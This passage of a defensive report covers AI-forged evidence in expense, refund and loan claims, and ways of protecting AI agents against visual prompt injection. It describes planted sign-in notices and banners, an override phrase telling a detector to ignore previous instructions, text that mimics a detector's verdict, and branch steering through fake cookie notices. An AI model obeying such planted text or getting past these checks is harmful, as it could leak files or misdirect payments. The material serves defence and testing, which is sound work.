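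In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people on pictures typical of small disputes, such as damaged goods, deliveries and receipts, using 200 real photos and 1,200 fakes from six image models. They deliberately recruited 136 people without specialised forensic training, who judged the images correctly 64.8% of the time. Accuracy was 48.5% on fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the strongest image models in the study.

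Four multimodal models never flagged a real picture as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Adjusting a confidence threshold might not help much, because the models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong.

Participants wrongly rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, more than in any other category. They knew that some images might be fake, which probably made them more suspicious than an accounts clerk would normally be. Even so, a company shouldn't accuse an employee just because a receipt looks odd. The slowest fifth of answers were the least accurate, probably because people spent more time on the hardest images.

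The four models tended to make the same mistakes, and people's mistakes were largely unrelated to theirs. Adding a human reviewer is therefore likely to help more than adding a second general-purpose model, but the reviewer needs better evidence than the picture's appearance.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the company receives 10,000 expense claims in a year and 1% have a forged receipt. Its detector has a true positive rate of 69.5% and a false alarm rate of 4%, the rates Yang and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6. The detector catches about 70 of the 100 forgeries and misses about 30. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 genuine claims, so only about 15% of the claims it flags have a forged receipt.

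In general, if p is the share of claims that are forged, t the true positive rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to other cases, always with 10,000 claims.

| Who judges | Share forged | Forgeries caught | Genuine claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 400 | 2% |
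| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 70 of 100 | 396 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 695 of 1,000 | 360 | 66% |
| Hive AI | 1% | 75 of 100 | 89 | 46% |
| Majority of five students | 1% | 63 of 100 | 2,673 | 2% |

Hive AI's true positive rate is slightly higher than Claude's, but its flags are correct three times as often because it raises fewer false alarms. When forgery is rare, the false alarm rate matters most, but it is hard to measure precisely. Hive AI's 0.9% rate is based on only four false alarms in 450 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. *SYNCRED-BENCH* gives Claude's false alarm rate as 4.0% in its table but 5.0% in its text. At 5.0%, Claude would flag 495 genuine claims, and only 12% of its flags would be correct.

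A detector can still be useful at these rates. A flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be forged as an average one, so it makes sense to check flagged claims first. At ten minutes each, checking the 466 flagged claims in the main example would take about 78 hours. But the company shouldn't reject a claim, let alone discipline anyone, because of a flag that is probably wrong. It also shouldn't treat unflagged claims as verified, since about 0.3% of them are still forged. These figures assume that the forgeries resemble the test images. A detector would probably catch a smaller share of forged receipts in which only one number was edited.

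### Refund fraud in Chinese e-commerce

Some businesses already pay out on photos alone. Large Chinese shopping platforms allow "refund only" claims, in which the customer gets the money back and keeps the product. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who had handled disputed refunds for merchants or platforms. One platform worker said the platform basically approved appeals of up to 20 yuan directly and treated them as an internal loss. Another said the platform's chatbots often mistook AI-generated images for evidence of real defects.

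The interviewees described pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and a phone case snapped in half. Some customers forged chat records in which the merchant appeared to agree to a refund. One altered photo supported claims against four shops at once.

Merchants looked for damage that made no physical sense, such as eggshell cracks with very regular edges. They also asked for a video or pictures from other angles, which are harder to fake consistently, but customers mostly declined. Searching for earlier copies of a photo exposed reused pictures but not newly generated ones. A company that handles refunds could compare each photo with those from its own past claims. This would cost little and would also catch genuine photos that had been reused.

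Better image detection would not catch all of the fraud. Interviewees described customers who ripped holes in clothes or broke mirrors and then photographed the damage. Those photos are real, so a detector would correctly accept them.

The interviews show how people commit this fraud, but not how common it is. Merchants bear the losses and often couldn't prove that a picture was fake, so some of their suspicions may have been wrong.

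### Expense receipts and loan documents

The evidence on expense receipts in these studies comes mostly from tests, not actual claims. Wu and colleagues cite figures showing that digital document forgeries rose 244% in 2024 and outnumbered physical ones for the first time, making up 57% of the total. Those figures cover many kinds of documents and forgery methods, so they don't show how many employees submit AI-made receipts.

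Loan staff have more experience with forged documents than most expense clerks, but in a small study in October they missed nearly all the forgeries. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms, all from one person. The agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers to create three fictional applicants and left every amount unchanged. Three experienced freelancers each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing that the documents had been altered.

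Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Only 14, or 10.6%, mentioned something the edits had caused. All 14 pointed to numbers that didn't match, such as two versions of an account number in the same statement. The reviewers also thought some transactions looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same.

The editing software had caused these mismatches by accident, and the researchers had knowingly left them in. Reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 whose only contradictions were with another file in the package. Software can easily compare numbers across dozens of files, which is tedious for a person. It would need to allow for applicants who have several accounts or have recently moved, and it would not detect a forgery in which every number had been replaced consistently.

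The 10.6% comes from only three reviewers, so it is weak evidence about loan staff in general. The study included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. The reviewers received $25 to $30 each and didn't make actual loan decisions. These researchers also work for Scam AI. Still, the study is useful evidence that a familiar layout and real transactions can make a forged statement look genuine to someone who reads statements for a living.

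### Identity documents are harder to fake

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Vinogradov tried to generate and edit identity documents with models including several versions of Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky 2.1, Flux, Qwen-Edit and Nano-Banana-Pro. The results often looked plausible at first glance but failed close inspection. The models distorted tiny print and smoothed out security patterns, sometimes outside the area he had asked them to change. Their portraits lacked the texture that laser engraving or inkjet printing leaves on a real card.

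This is consistent with the results for receipts. An identity card has physical features that its makers designed to be hard to copy, while an ordinary receipt is plain text on cheap paper and an online receipt has no paper.

Vinogradov judged the images as a forensic examiner would, but didn't count how many would pass. He didn't test GPT-Image-2, so his finding doesn't show that current image models can't forge an identity card. He also warns that blur, compression and poor lighting hide the details an examiner needs. A company that accepts small, blurry photos of identity cards loses most of the benefit of those details. He recommends requiring high resolution and asking for a short video of the person tilting the card, which should make the hologram change.

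### Provenance records and screenshots

A detector infers an image's origin from its pixels, but some files include a record of it. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or an editing program attach a history to an image. The history can record which device or program made the image and what later programs changed. A cryptographic signature ties the history to that file, so software can tell if someone has altered either the image or the history since it was signed.

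A screenshot loses this record because the computer copies only the pixels on the screen into a new file. Chat and email programs that recompress pictures may drop it too. A missing record proves nothing, because an honest employee may have sent a screenshot and a forger may have taken one to remove a record of AI editing. A valid record from an image generator is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't show that the stated purchase never happened.

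A genuine record can also accompany a false claim. If someone prints a forged receipt and photographs it with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera will accurately record that it took the picture.

Provenance records are most useful when the company controls how people take the picture. Its expense app could open the camera, sign each photo immediately and refuse uploads from the phone's gallery. A forger would then have to photograph a printout of the fake or a screen displaying it, which takes more effort. The app would still need another way to accept online receipts. Because multimodal models typically don't receive metadata, separate software has to check the original file's provenance record before preprocessing.

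Some image generators also hide a watermark in the pixels. Yang and colleagues note that recent watermarks increasingly survive cropping, compression and resizing, so some may also survive a screenshot. But a watermark check can detect only images from generators that add one, and it can't detect edits to a PDF's text.

### Confirm the fact at its source

The information in a screenshot of an order, payment or chat is usually also stored in a database. If the company or its platform has access to that database, it should ask for the order number and look up the record instead of judging the screenshot, so that a convincing fake doesn't affect the decision. If a screenshot shows a merchant agreeing to a refund, for example, the merchant can check the platform's chat log.

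| Claim | Where to confirm it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt paid with a company card | The card statement | That the purchase was for work |
| Receipt paid in cash | The shop, if it keeps records and will answer | Who paid |
| Screenshot of an order or chat | The order system or chat log | Very little |
| Photo of mouldy food | Order and delivery records | That the food was mouldy |
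| Loan applicant's income | The bank or payroll provider, with permission | That the income will continue |
| Identity card | The issuing authority, where the law allows it | That the card belongs to the person presenting it |

Company cards make this easy for most expenses. The model extracts the shop, date and amount from the receipt, and ordinary code looks for a matching card payment. The code should allow for tips, exchange rates and payments that appear a few days late. It should also check for later credits, because an employee could claim for a purchase and then return it. The code would find no payment matching the 480-euro receipt, however good the forgery looked.

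An expense is harder to confirm when an employee pays in cash or with a personal card. The company could require employees to use a company card above a certain amount and accept some risk below it. A detector is more useful for the remaining claims, because it can help the company decide which ones justify a call to the shop.

Whoever makes that call should get the phone number from an independent source. In *AIForge-Doc*, 931 of the edited fields were telephone numbers. A forger who replaces the number on a receipt with their own could answer the call. For the same reason, bank records should come from the bank or through a service it has authorised, not from another PDF the applicant supplies.

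Spoiled food is the hardest case in the table. The order system can confirm that a customer bought a durian and that it arrived, but only the customer knows whether it was mouldy. Sending it back would take too long and might cost more than the fruit. The seller can ask for a live video, compare the photo with earlier claims and limit how many refunds one account can get without returning anything. Below some price, refunding a claim will be cheaper than investigating it, as the Chinese platforms have concluded. But that limit should apply to an account's total refunds over several months, because a forger could otherwise make many small claims.

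## Choosing and combining defences

A cap on refunds per account limits the company's losses even when nobody recognises a forged photo. Similarly, some defences for agents limit what a fooled model can do, while others try to recognise an attack or make the model resist it.

When the shopping agent opens a page with a false "session expired" notice, the company has several chances to stop the attack. A detector can inspect the page, the model can ignore the notice, a separate check can reject the proposed click, and a person can refuse to approve it. Each defence takes time or money or leaves some tasks unfinished, so using all of them for every system would be wasteful.

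### Detectors that read the page

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the screenshot, which suits computer-use agents. Part of it measures how unevenly detail is spread across the screen. If g is the size of the change in brightness at a pixel, the program calculates

φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

Busy pages with photos and text usually score high, and pages with large smooth areas score low. A score below 4,450 counts as suspicious. Two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672.

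SnapGuard also looks for suspicious wording. It inverts the pixels closest to white and runs OCR on both the original and the altered screenshot. If off-white letters with a brightness of 235 sit on a white background of 255, the inversion turns the background to 0 and leaves the letters at 235, so OCR can read them easily. The program then searches the text for requests for a click or a password, and for attempts to change the agent's task.

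SnapGuard flagged an average of 66% of attacks across eight kinds, took 1.8 seconds per image and needed no graphics processor. GPT-4o, used as a detector, flagged 55% and took 14.5 seconds, but it raised no false alarms. SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, perhaps because harmless pages also often have plain backgrounds and "Sign in" buttons. It did worst on screenshots of shopping pages with altered product images, flagging 13%.

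Two other detectors are small multimodal models that read the user's request, the screenshot and the page's text. They run alongside the agent and usually finish before it chooses its next action, so they add little or no delay. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) was trained on about 5,400 examples, all made with GPT-5. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, was trained on about 177,000 examples from real and simulated sites. Roughly half of WARD's examples were harmless, including pages with ordinary pop-ups and banners, so that the detector would learn not to flag every instruction.

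| Detector | What it reads | Attacks flagged in *VPI-Bench* | Harmless pages flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 81–82% | 14% | 1.8 seconds |
| WebAgentGuard, larger version | Screenshot and page text | 78–88% | 12–14% | 3 or 10 seconds |
| WARD, larger version | Screenshot and page text | 100% | 0.2% | 2.4 seconds |

WebAgentGuard has two detection rates and two times because the papers report different results. Its developers measured a detection rate of 88% and a time of 3.2 seconds, while the later WARD paper measured 78% and about 10 seconds on the same type of processor. Results also differ for attacks on the detector itself. Chen and colleagues planted an order to ignore all previous instructions and return a negative verdict, which made little difference to detection or even improved it. Cao and colleagues planted text that imitated the detector's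 own answers, and the larger version of WebAgentGuard then flagged only 23% to 76% of the attacks in their main test set.

WARD, which had trained on attacks of this kind, still flagged all of them. Its perfect scores deserve some caution, though, because WebAgentGuard also looked robust until someone tried a better attack. When an attacker had ten attempts to rewrite each attack, 3% to 6% of the attacks got through. Cao and colleagues also warn that WARD may miss adversarial perturbations, which contain no instruction to detect.

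A company could instead ask a large general-purpose model to inspect each page. In the WARD test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 97.4% of attacks, but its accuracy score implies that it also flagged about 17% of harmless pages. On 500 harmless pages a day, it would raise about 80 false alarms. SnapGuard would raise about 70, and WARD about one if its results on ordinary browsing tasks held for the company's pages. This difference matters more than a few percentage points in the detection rate, because employees would soon stop reading 70 warnings a day.

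### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the model's standing instructions warning it about malicious content. This adds almost no time or cost, but it has little effect. In *VPI-Bench*, a warning reduced average attack success from 33.7% to 33.0% for a computer-use agent and from 77.0% to 75.0% for a browser-use agent. On the Amazon pages, the warning increased attack success against the computer-use agent from 32% to 42%.

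*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on the open agent OpenCUA, a drop from 32% to 24%. The company may as well include a warning, but it shouldn't give an agent extra access because of one.

### Models trained to resist

Developers can train a model on tasks in which a page, file or image contains a planted instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. This protection adds no extra step or delay for the customer. But the customer can't inspect the training, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

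Chen and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that such training had largely failed, with attack success often above 80%, but their evidence came from a 2025 test of older models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, shows rapid improvement since then. In computer use, a single attack succeeded 18% to 20% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 12% to 14% on Sonnet 4.6, and about 0.4% on Mythos Preview.

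Without added safeguards, Mythos Preview failed in one of 148 browser-use cases. With so few cases, the true failure rate on similar attacks could be nearly 4%.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. On a separate benchmark in the same card, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% of the time with 100. (The summary also gives 0.1% for one attempt, so the single-attempt rate is uncertain.) If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, so the model's weaknesses seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios. Even so, a stranger who can send 100 emails is about eight times as likely to succeed as one who sends a single email.

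Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against that generation in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Because this rate comes from coding tasks, it shouldn't be used to estimate the shopping agent's risk.

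Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for this resistance, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on prompt injection in agents. A company that uses the current model should take its prompt injection rates from that card, because the older figures describe different models.

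Even with a current rate, the company may not have an answer to its question about images. Anthropic divides its tests into coding, computer use and browser use, and adds a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for working attacks. The card's contents list has no separate heading for images. Computer-use tests involve screenshots, but a combined rate doesn't show whether a model resists a command in a banner as well as one in the page's text.

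OpenAI and Google make cautious claims about their defences. OpenAI says its rule that text in images has no authority is not yet fully in place in its production models, and Google calls its work on indirect injection in Workspace a "continuous approach". Neither statement includes an attack success rate for browser or computer use that a buyer could consult.

Outside tests suggest large differences between models. The document test by Zhang and colleagues put the commands in images. Some recent models never made the attacker's tool call, while others made it in most cases. In the Mythos Preview comparison, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded up to 75.6% of the time against Gemini models. Before relying on any developer's figure, the company should ask which version and task it covers, whether the attacks included images, and how many attempts the attacker had.

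### Checks on each proposed action

An action check examines what the agent is about to do, so it can catch attacks that the detector missed, as well as ordinary mistakes by the agent. Ning and colleagues built one called DeAction, which needs the user's request, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a short written summary of earlier steps.

If the agent tries to click "Sign in" on the false notice, DeAction first runs a quick check that approves only obvious steps, such as typing "toner" into a search box. Because this click isn't obvious, a longer analysis looks for suspicious instructions on the screen, works out what the click would do, predicts the result and compares it with the user's request. Comparing prices doesn't require an account, so DeAction should reject the click and explain why. The agent can then propose another action, up to three times.

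In tests based on *RedTeamCUA*, DeAction cut attack success from 60% to 6% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent, and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA. On ordinary tasks, the completion rate fell by 2.2 percentage points for the Claude agent and rose by 4.7 points for OpenAI's agent and 0.6 points for OpenCUA.

That is surprising, because DeAction made many mistakes on recorded actions. With the same underlying model, it caught 86% of the bad actions but, judging by its precision, also rejected about 25% of the good ones. The likely explanation is that a rejection doesn't end the task. In the live tests, the agent proposed an acceptable action after 78% of rejections. A false alarm therefore usually delays the agent by a few seconds, but it does much more harm when the detector stops the task.

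DeAction took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step. For a 20-step purchase, that adds about two and a half minutes, which matters little if the agent works in the background. If each check uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the checks cost 3.6 cents per step, or 72 cents per purchase, at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens). Ning and colleagues saved 65% by using smaller models for the quick check and the summaries. The same saving would reduce the cost to about 25 cents per purchase.

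The check also has to read the screen, so a well-disguised instruction can mislead it, and it sometimes misidentifies what the agent is about to click. It helps little when an altered photo makes the agent choose the wrong chair, because the user did ask the agent to click on a chair.

### Asking the user

Chen and colleagues use confirmation as a backup for their detector. The agent's action goes ahead if the detector approves the page. Otherwise the software asks the user, and the task ends if the user refuses. When they simulated a user who recognised a harmless page and let the task continue, the agent recovered some of the tasks that false alarms had stopped.

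User confirmation is weak when the user approves everything. *RedTeamCUA* found that this made attacks on OpenAI's Operator about four times as successful. Asking rarely and showing facts that the attacker can't rewrite can reduce this risk. Ordinary code should take the recipient, attachments and amount directly from the command the agent wants to run. If the agent writes the confirmation itself, an attacker who controls the agent may also control the description of what the user is approving.

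Each approval should cover one action. A user who accepts a harmless page early in a task hasn't agreed to a payment ten steps later.

### Take away access first

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs. The company should run its mail, expense and shopping roles as separate systems with separate accounts, so the inbox assistant has no purchasing tool.

Giving an assistant only the permissions its task needs, known as least privilege, takes some setup time but adds no delay to the task. It works equally well against legible text, faint text and altered pixels, because an attacker can't use a permission the assistant doesn't have. But least privilege can't remove access that the task needs. An assistant that summarises invoices has to read them, so an attacker can still try to change the summary.

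### Separate reading from acting

In a dual-model design, the model that reads untrusted material can't use tools, and the model that plans actions never receives that material. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this pattern in 2023. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds rules about where data may go.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to reply to a paper supplier's latest email with the total of its October invoice. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program:

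1. Find the latest email from the supplier.
2. Ask the reading model for the October total, as a number.
3. Draft a reply to the sender that contains the number.

Ordinary software then runs the program. The reading model receives the email, including the banner with the request for last month's invoices, but it can only return a number. The program has no forwarding step, so in this task the banner can at most make the total wrong.

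A request to send the invoice to "the address in the email" is a harder case because the program does need to send something, and the attacker can supply the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL handles this by labelling every value with facts such as its source and running a small policy check before each tool call. A policy could allow an address from an email to appear in a draft but not in the recipient field of a message with attachments. Someone has to write these policies, and a strict one will block some legitimate requests.

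*CaMeLoT*, published in September, extends this by checking a plan before it runs against rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic. For example, the company might require an approval before any payment.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) applies CaMeL to systems in which several agents pass data to each other. Without this protection, an instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to one with more access. The company would have this problem if its inbox assistant sent purchase requests to the shopping agent. The label that marks text as coming from an outsider should therefore stay with the text when another agent receives it.

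The paper also reports that on AgentDojo, a text-based test, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. The drop in completed tasks was fairly small.

### A planner that never sees the screen

CaMeL is harder to use with screenshots, because a computer-use agent normally needs to see the result of each click before choosing the next one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance.

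The plan contains instructions such as "if a cookie notice is visible, find its button and click it; otherwise search for the product". A reading model describes each screenshot, another call compares the description with the expected condition, and the software follows the matching branch. The planner never receives the description, so text on the screen can't add an action to the plan.

These plans are long. A typical AgentDojo plan had about 52 lines of code and five tool calls, while a computer-use plan had about 213 lines and 41 calls. Roughly half the steps in a computer-use plan were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt.

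Isolation makes the agent much less useful. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version completed 28% with its first plan. At least one of five plans worked for 57% of the tasks, which is the figure behind the paper's headline claim. The 57% figure assumes that someone can tell which plan succeeded and that trying several is acceptable, but a company can't, for example, place five orders and keep the best one. Performance depended mostly on the planner, so newer models may do better.

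The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. A variant called Fides, which calls the planner again at every step without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many.

Even with isolation, an attacker can influence which prepared branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The attack added no new instruction to the plan, which already included a step for closing such notices. The reading model therefore returned the position of the advert's button, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

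The researchers tried two defences. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack when the code labelled the banner as an advertisement, but failed with another type of banner. Asking a second model to verify the click couldn't reliably separate false cookie notices from real ones without blocking ordinary tasks. The second check also failed against an advert with altered pixels. It raised token use to 6.57 times the ordinary agent's.

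They had left out CaMeL's data policies, partly because a command such as "click at 640, 412" has no fixed meaning to check against a policy. Checking where a click leads, as described earlier, supplies some of the missing meaning.

### Fixed destinations, and what remains

The company can apply the same idea to everything that leaves its systems. The inbox assistant can address drafts only to people already in the conversation, payments can go only to bank accounts in the supplier database, and orders can go only to the office. Only employees should be able to change these lists, using a separate program that doesn't accept changes from the agents. Otherwise an injected instruction could make an agent add the attacker's address and then send the files to it.

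A permitted destination can still be dangerous, as EchoLeak showed. Similarly, a marketplace may be on the list of permitted sites, but a message to a seller there may reach the attacker.

Restricting an assistant's actions doesn't make its answers true. An assistant with no tools can still describe a fraudulent email as urgent and legitimate, and an employee may then make the payment. Restrictions also don't prevent a bad choice among permitted actions, such as buying the more expensive of two chairs from approved shops. These cases still need the outside checks described earlier, such as comparing prices with ordinary code.

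### How much detection can achieve

Researchers disagree about whether detection and training can ever be enough. Cao and colleagues are optimistic, arguing that realistic attacks contain visible or readable instructions, which a well-trained detector can find almost every time without slowing the agent down. They consider pixel attacks less practical because the attacker needs a suitable model and has to adjust the image to the page.

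Foerster and colleagues object that detectors recognise patterns, so an attacker can keep looking for one they miss. Their design prevents on-screen text from adding a new action, however the attacker words it. David C thinks nobody may ever eliminate prompt injection from language models, which is another reason to limit what a fooled model can do.

The fall from nearly 20% to 0.4% in Anthropic's computer-use tests is a strong reason to take trained resistance seriously. But branch steering shows that isolation guarantees less than a buyer might assume, and the low completion rate shows that isolation can leave many tasks unfinished.

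Much of the dispute depends on how much one successful attack can cost. Suppose the company receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.4% of them, or four, succeed. If the worst result of each is a wasted order of 200 euros, the annual loss is at most 800 euros, and a better detector may cost more than it saves. If each could redirect a supplier payment of 50,000 euros, the loss could reach 200,000 euros, and even a very good detection rate isn't enough.

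Combining a detector with a model trained to resist attacks helps, but the company shouldn't simply multiply their failure rates. If the model follows 1% of attacks and the detector misses 10%, the combined rate is 0.1% only if the failures are unrelated. A convincing false notice may well get past both, because both judge the same picture. A spending limit doesn't depend on the picture, so it complements either defence better than they complement each other.

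### A choice for the three systems

For the company in the example, the following set-up would be reasonable.

| System | What it may do | Main defence | Added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the current conversation and write drafts | Separate reading and planning models | A person sends each message |
| Expenses | Extract the shop, date, amount and currency | Ordinary code decides on the claim | A person reviews claims without a card match |
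| Browsing | Compare products and fill a basket on approved sites | Fixed sites, payees and delivery address | Page detector, action check, spending limit |

The mail system suits a dual-model design because most requests follow a few predictable patterns, such as summarising a message or drafting a reply, and the planner can write plans for these without seeing a banner. Summaries are harder to handle because they are free text and may repeat an attacker's claims. The software should show them to the employee but never pass them to the planner. When an employee sends a draft, the screen should display the real recipient and every attachment.

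A detector is optional for mail because people already control what gets sent. SnapGuard flagged 75% of attacks in embedded images and 4% of harmless images, so a company that receives 500 pictures a day would get about 20 false alarms a day. It could hold flagged messages for inspection, but most companies of this size could do without the detector.

The expense checker doesn't need to be an agent. The model reads the receipt and fills in four fields, and ordinary code compares them with the card statement and the expense policy. If the small print includes a statement that the finance department has already approved the claim, the model has no field to record it in and no approval tool to call. The small print could still make the model report a false amount, but that amount wouldn't match the card statement. Cash claims go to a person. This design also costs less than the original because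 it needs only one short model call per receipt.

Browsing is harder, because neither the products nor the pages are predictable. Under full isolation, the agent's first plan completes only 28% of tasks, so employees would do most of the shopping themselves. The company can instead use an ordinary agent with a well-tested model and limit it to a list of approved shops. The agent runs in a fresh browser without company files and stops once the items are in the basket. Ordinary code then checks the price and delivery address, and a person approves anything above, say, 100 euros.

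A detector like WARD is worth adding here because it rarely interrupts and finishes before most agents have chosen their next action. DeAction adds two and a half minutes to each purchase, which is acceptable for toner that isn't needed until Thursday. An employee who wants to research products on unfamiliar sites can use a second agent that has no shop account or payment access, then decide whether to add a new supplier.

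A seller on an approved site could still use an altered photo to win an order for a slightly worse chair. With a 100-euro limit per unapproved order and a monthly cap on the total, the company can afford an occasional purchase like this.

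## Testing a system and reading the results

The company can't yet say how safe this set-up is, because every rate it relies on was measured with someone else's agent, pages and attackers. Its own mail gateway, standing instructions and model version could make the real rate much higher or lower. To find out, it has to run a test that attacks its own systems. Understanding how such a test works also helps the company judge a vendor's figures.

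### Decide what counts as harm

Before the first run, testers should write down what outcome counts as harm, and it should be one that ordinary logs can confirm. For the mail system, this could be a draft addressed to somebody outside the conversation. For the expense checker, it could be an approval without a matching card payment, and for the browsing agent, text typed into a page outside the approved sites. "The agent was manipulated" is too vague, because two people could judge the same run differently.

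An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to three open models in rarely used languages and scored the same attack in several ways. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 96.0%. When another model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Of 50 answers the researchers checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. There is much less room for disagreement when an attack is meant to send a file to a server, because the server log can show whether the file arrived.

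An average success rate can also hide the most damaging attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five planted tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program. Stealing the user's files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the email. The company should therefore report a separate rate for each harm.

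### Build a harmless version of every attack

The harmless version of the supplier's banner is the same picture with a delivery date in place of the instruction, in the same font and position. The harmless version of the false "session expired" notice is a genuine notice on the shop's own page. A detector that flags both the attack and its harmless version has learned to recognise notices in general and can't tell which ones are attacks.

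Harmless versions also show how often the bad outcome happens without an attacker. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, also ran its target models on harmless documents and subtracted the rate at which the suspicious behaviour appeared there. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) kept a case in its repeated tests only if the model chose a safe action in at least three of five clean runs. Without a check like this, an agent that often orders the wrong toner would appear to have been hijacked.

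### Run the whole system in a sandbox

A test email should take the same route as a real one, through the gateway, file converter, resizing software, model and approval screen, because testing the model alone can give a very different attack success rate. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% when improved safeguards were added. For Sonnet 4, the safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%.

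Attack success also depends on the kind of task. The news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a system through the screen, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

The test should not touch real accounts. The sandbox needs invented passwords, invoices from made-up suppliers, harmless files in place of malware, and local copies of the websites. A network rule should block all other connections. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge that used an ordinary Gmail account. Google's fraud detection suspended the account, and getting it back took three days.

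Each run also needs to start without anything left over from earlier runs. At first, Irarrázaval's assistant read its emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. It also wrote in its memory that the volume of emails suggested a security exercise. It leaked nothing in more than 6,000 attempts, but many of those were probably easier to resist than a single attack email arriving on its own. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) keeps runs separate by giving each one its own process and a new temporary workspace.

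### Repeat each case, then revise the attacks

The same input can lead to different actions on different runs, so testing each case once isn't enough. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

After the first round, testers should get the defence's documentation and its explanation for each alarm, then rewrite the attacks that failed. They should develop attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on another, so that the measured success rate doesn't depend on tricks that suit a single page. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81% on tasks the testers hadn't used to develop it.

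Recording how many tries each success took is also useful, because two defences that can both be beaten may differ in how much effort that takes. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually got past a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. For teams that got past a language model acting as judge, the average was 506, nearly six times as many.

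### AdaptiveVPI

AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that Haichuan Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, follows most of this procedure and is a good example. Its attacks resemble the false "session expired" notice. A pop-up on an ordinary page displays a polite request, and nothing on the screen shows that the button leads to the attacker's server.

The benchmark has 360 pages, 180 for computer-use agents and 180 for browser-use agents. Each set combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes (10 × 6 × 3 = 180). The websites were local imitations of sites including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, and each came with an innocent task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. Two of the pop-ups were human-verification checks, two were sign-in notices and two were permission requests. Each could lead to a file download, a false sign-in page or a page asking for permission. The passwords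 were invented and the files were harmless. With three runs per page, each defence was tested in 540 runs for each type of agent.

| Measure | What the agent did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
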